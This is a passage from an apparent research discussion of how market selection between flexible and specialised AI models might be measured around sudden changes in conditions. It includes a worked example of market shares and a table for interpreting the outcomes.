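4. Repeat the comparison for many changes, and for random dates on which nothing important happened.

The dates need to be random because Anthropic and OpenAI together release a new main model about every 30 days, so any eight-week period is likely to include two releases that could lead customers to switch for other reasons.

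How quickly developers retrain specialised models can determine whether the same changes in conditions preserve flexibility or let it decline. Suppose conditions change abruptly once a year. Flexible models gain on specialised ones at s = 0.1 a week for the eight weeks after the change, then lose at 0.02 a week for the other 44. If they start with half of the market, their share rises to 69% and then falls to 48% by the end of the year, so selection nearly maintains them. But if developers retrain the specialised models within four weeks, the flexible models' share rises to only 60% and ends the year at 36%.

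| After the change, specialised models | In the calm period, they | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lose share | Regain it | Flexibility helps during change but has a disadvantage in calm periods |
| Lose share | Do not regain it | The change made their speciality obsolete, or flexibility has little disadvantage |
| Keep their share | Keep it | The change did not affect the models much, or customers or developers adapted quickly |
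| Keep their share | Gain more | Specialised models are better value and the change was too small to matter |

If flexible models lost users in calm periods and regained users after conditions changed, that would show that selection on flexibility changes direction with conditions. Selection might still reduce flexibility overall, because the losses could be larger than the gains, so researchers would have to add up both over several complete cycles. To find out where the flexibility came from, they would also have to check whether developers made later models more flexible after flexible ones had gained users. If developers did so just as often after flexible models had lost users, the cause would more likely be design than selection.
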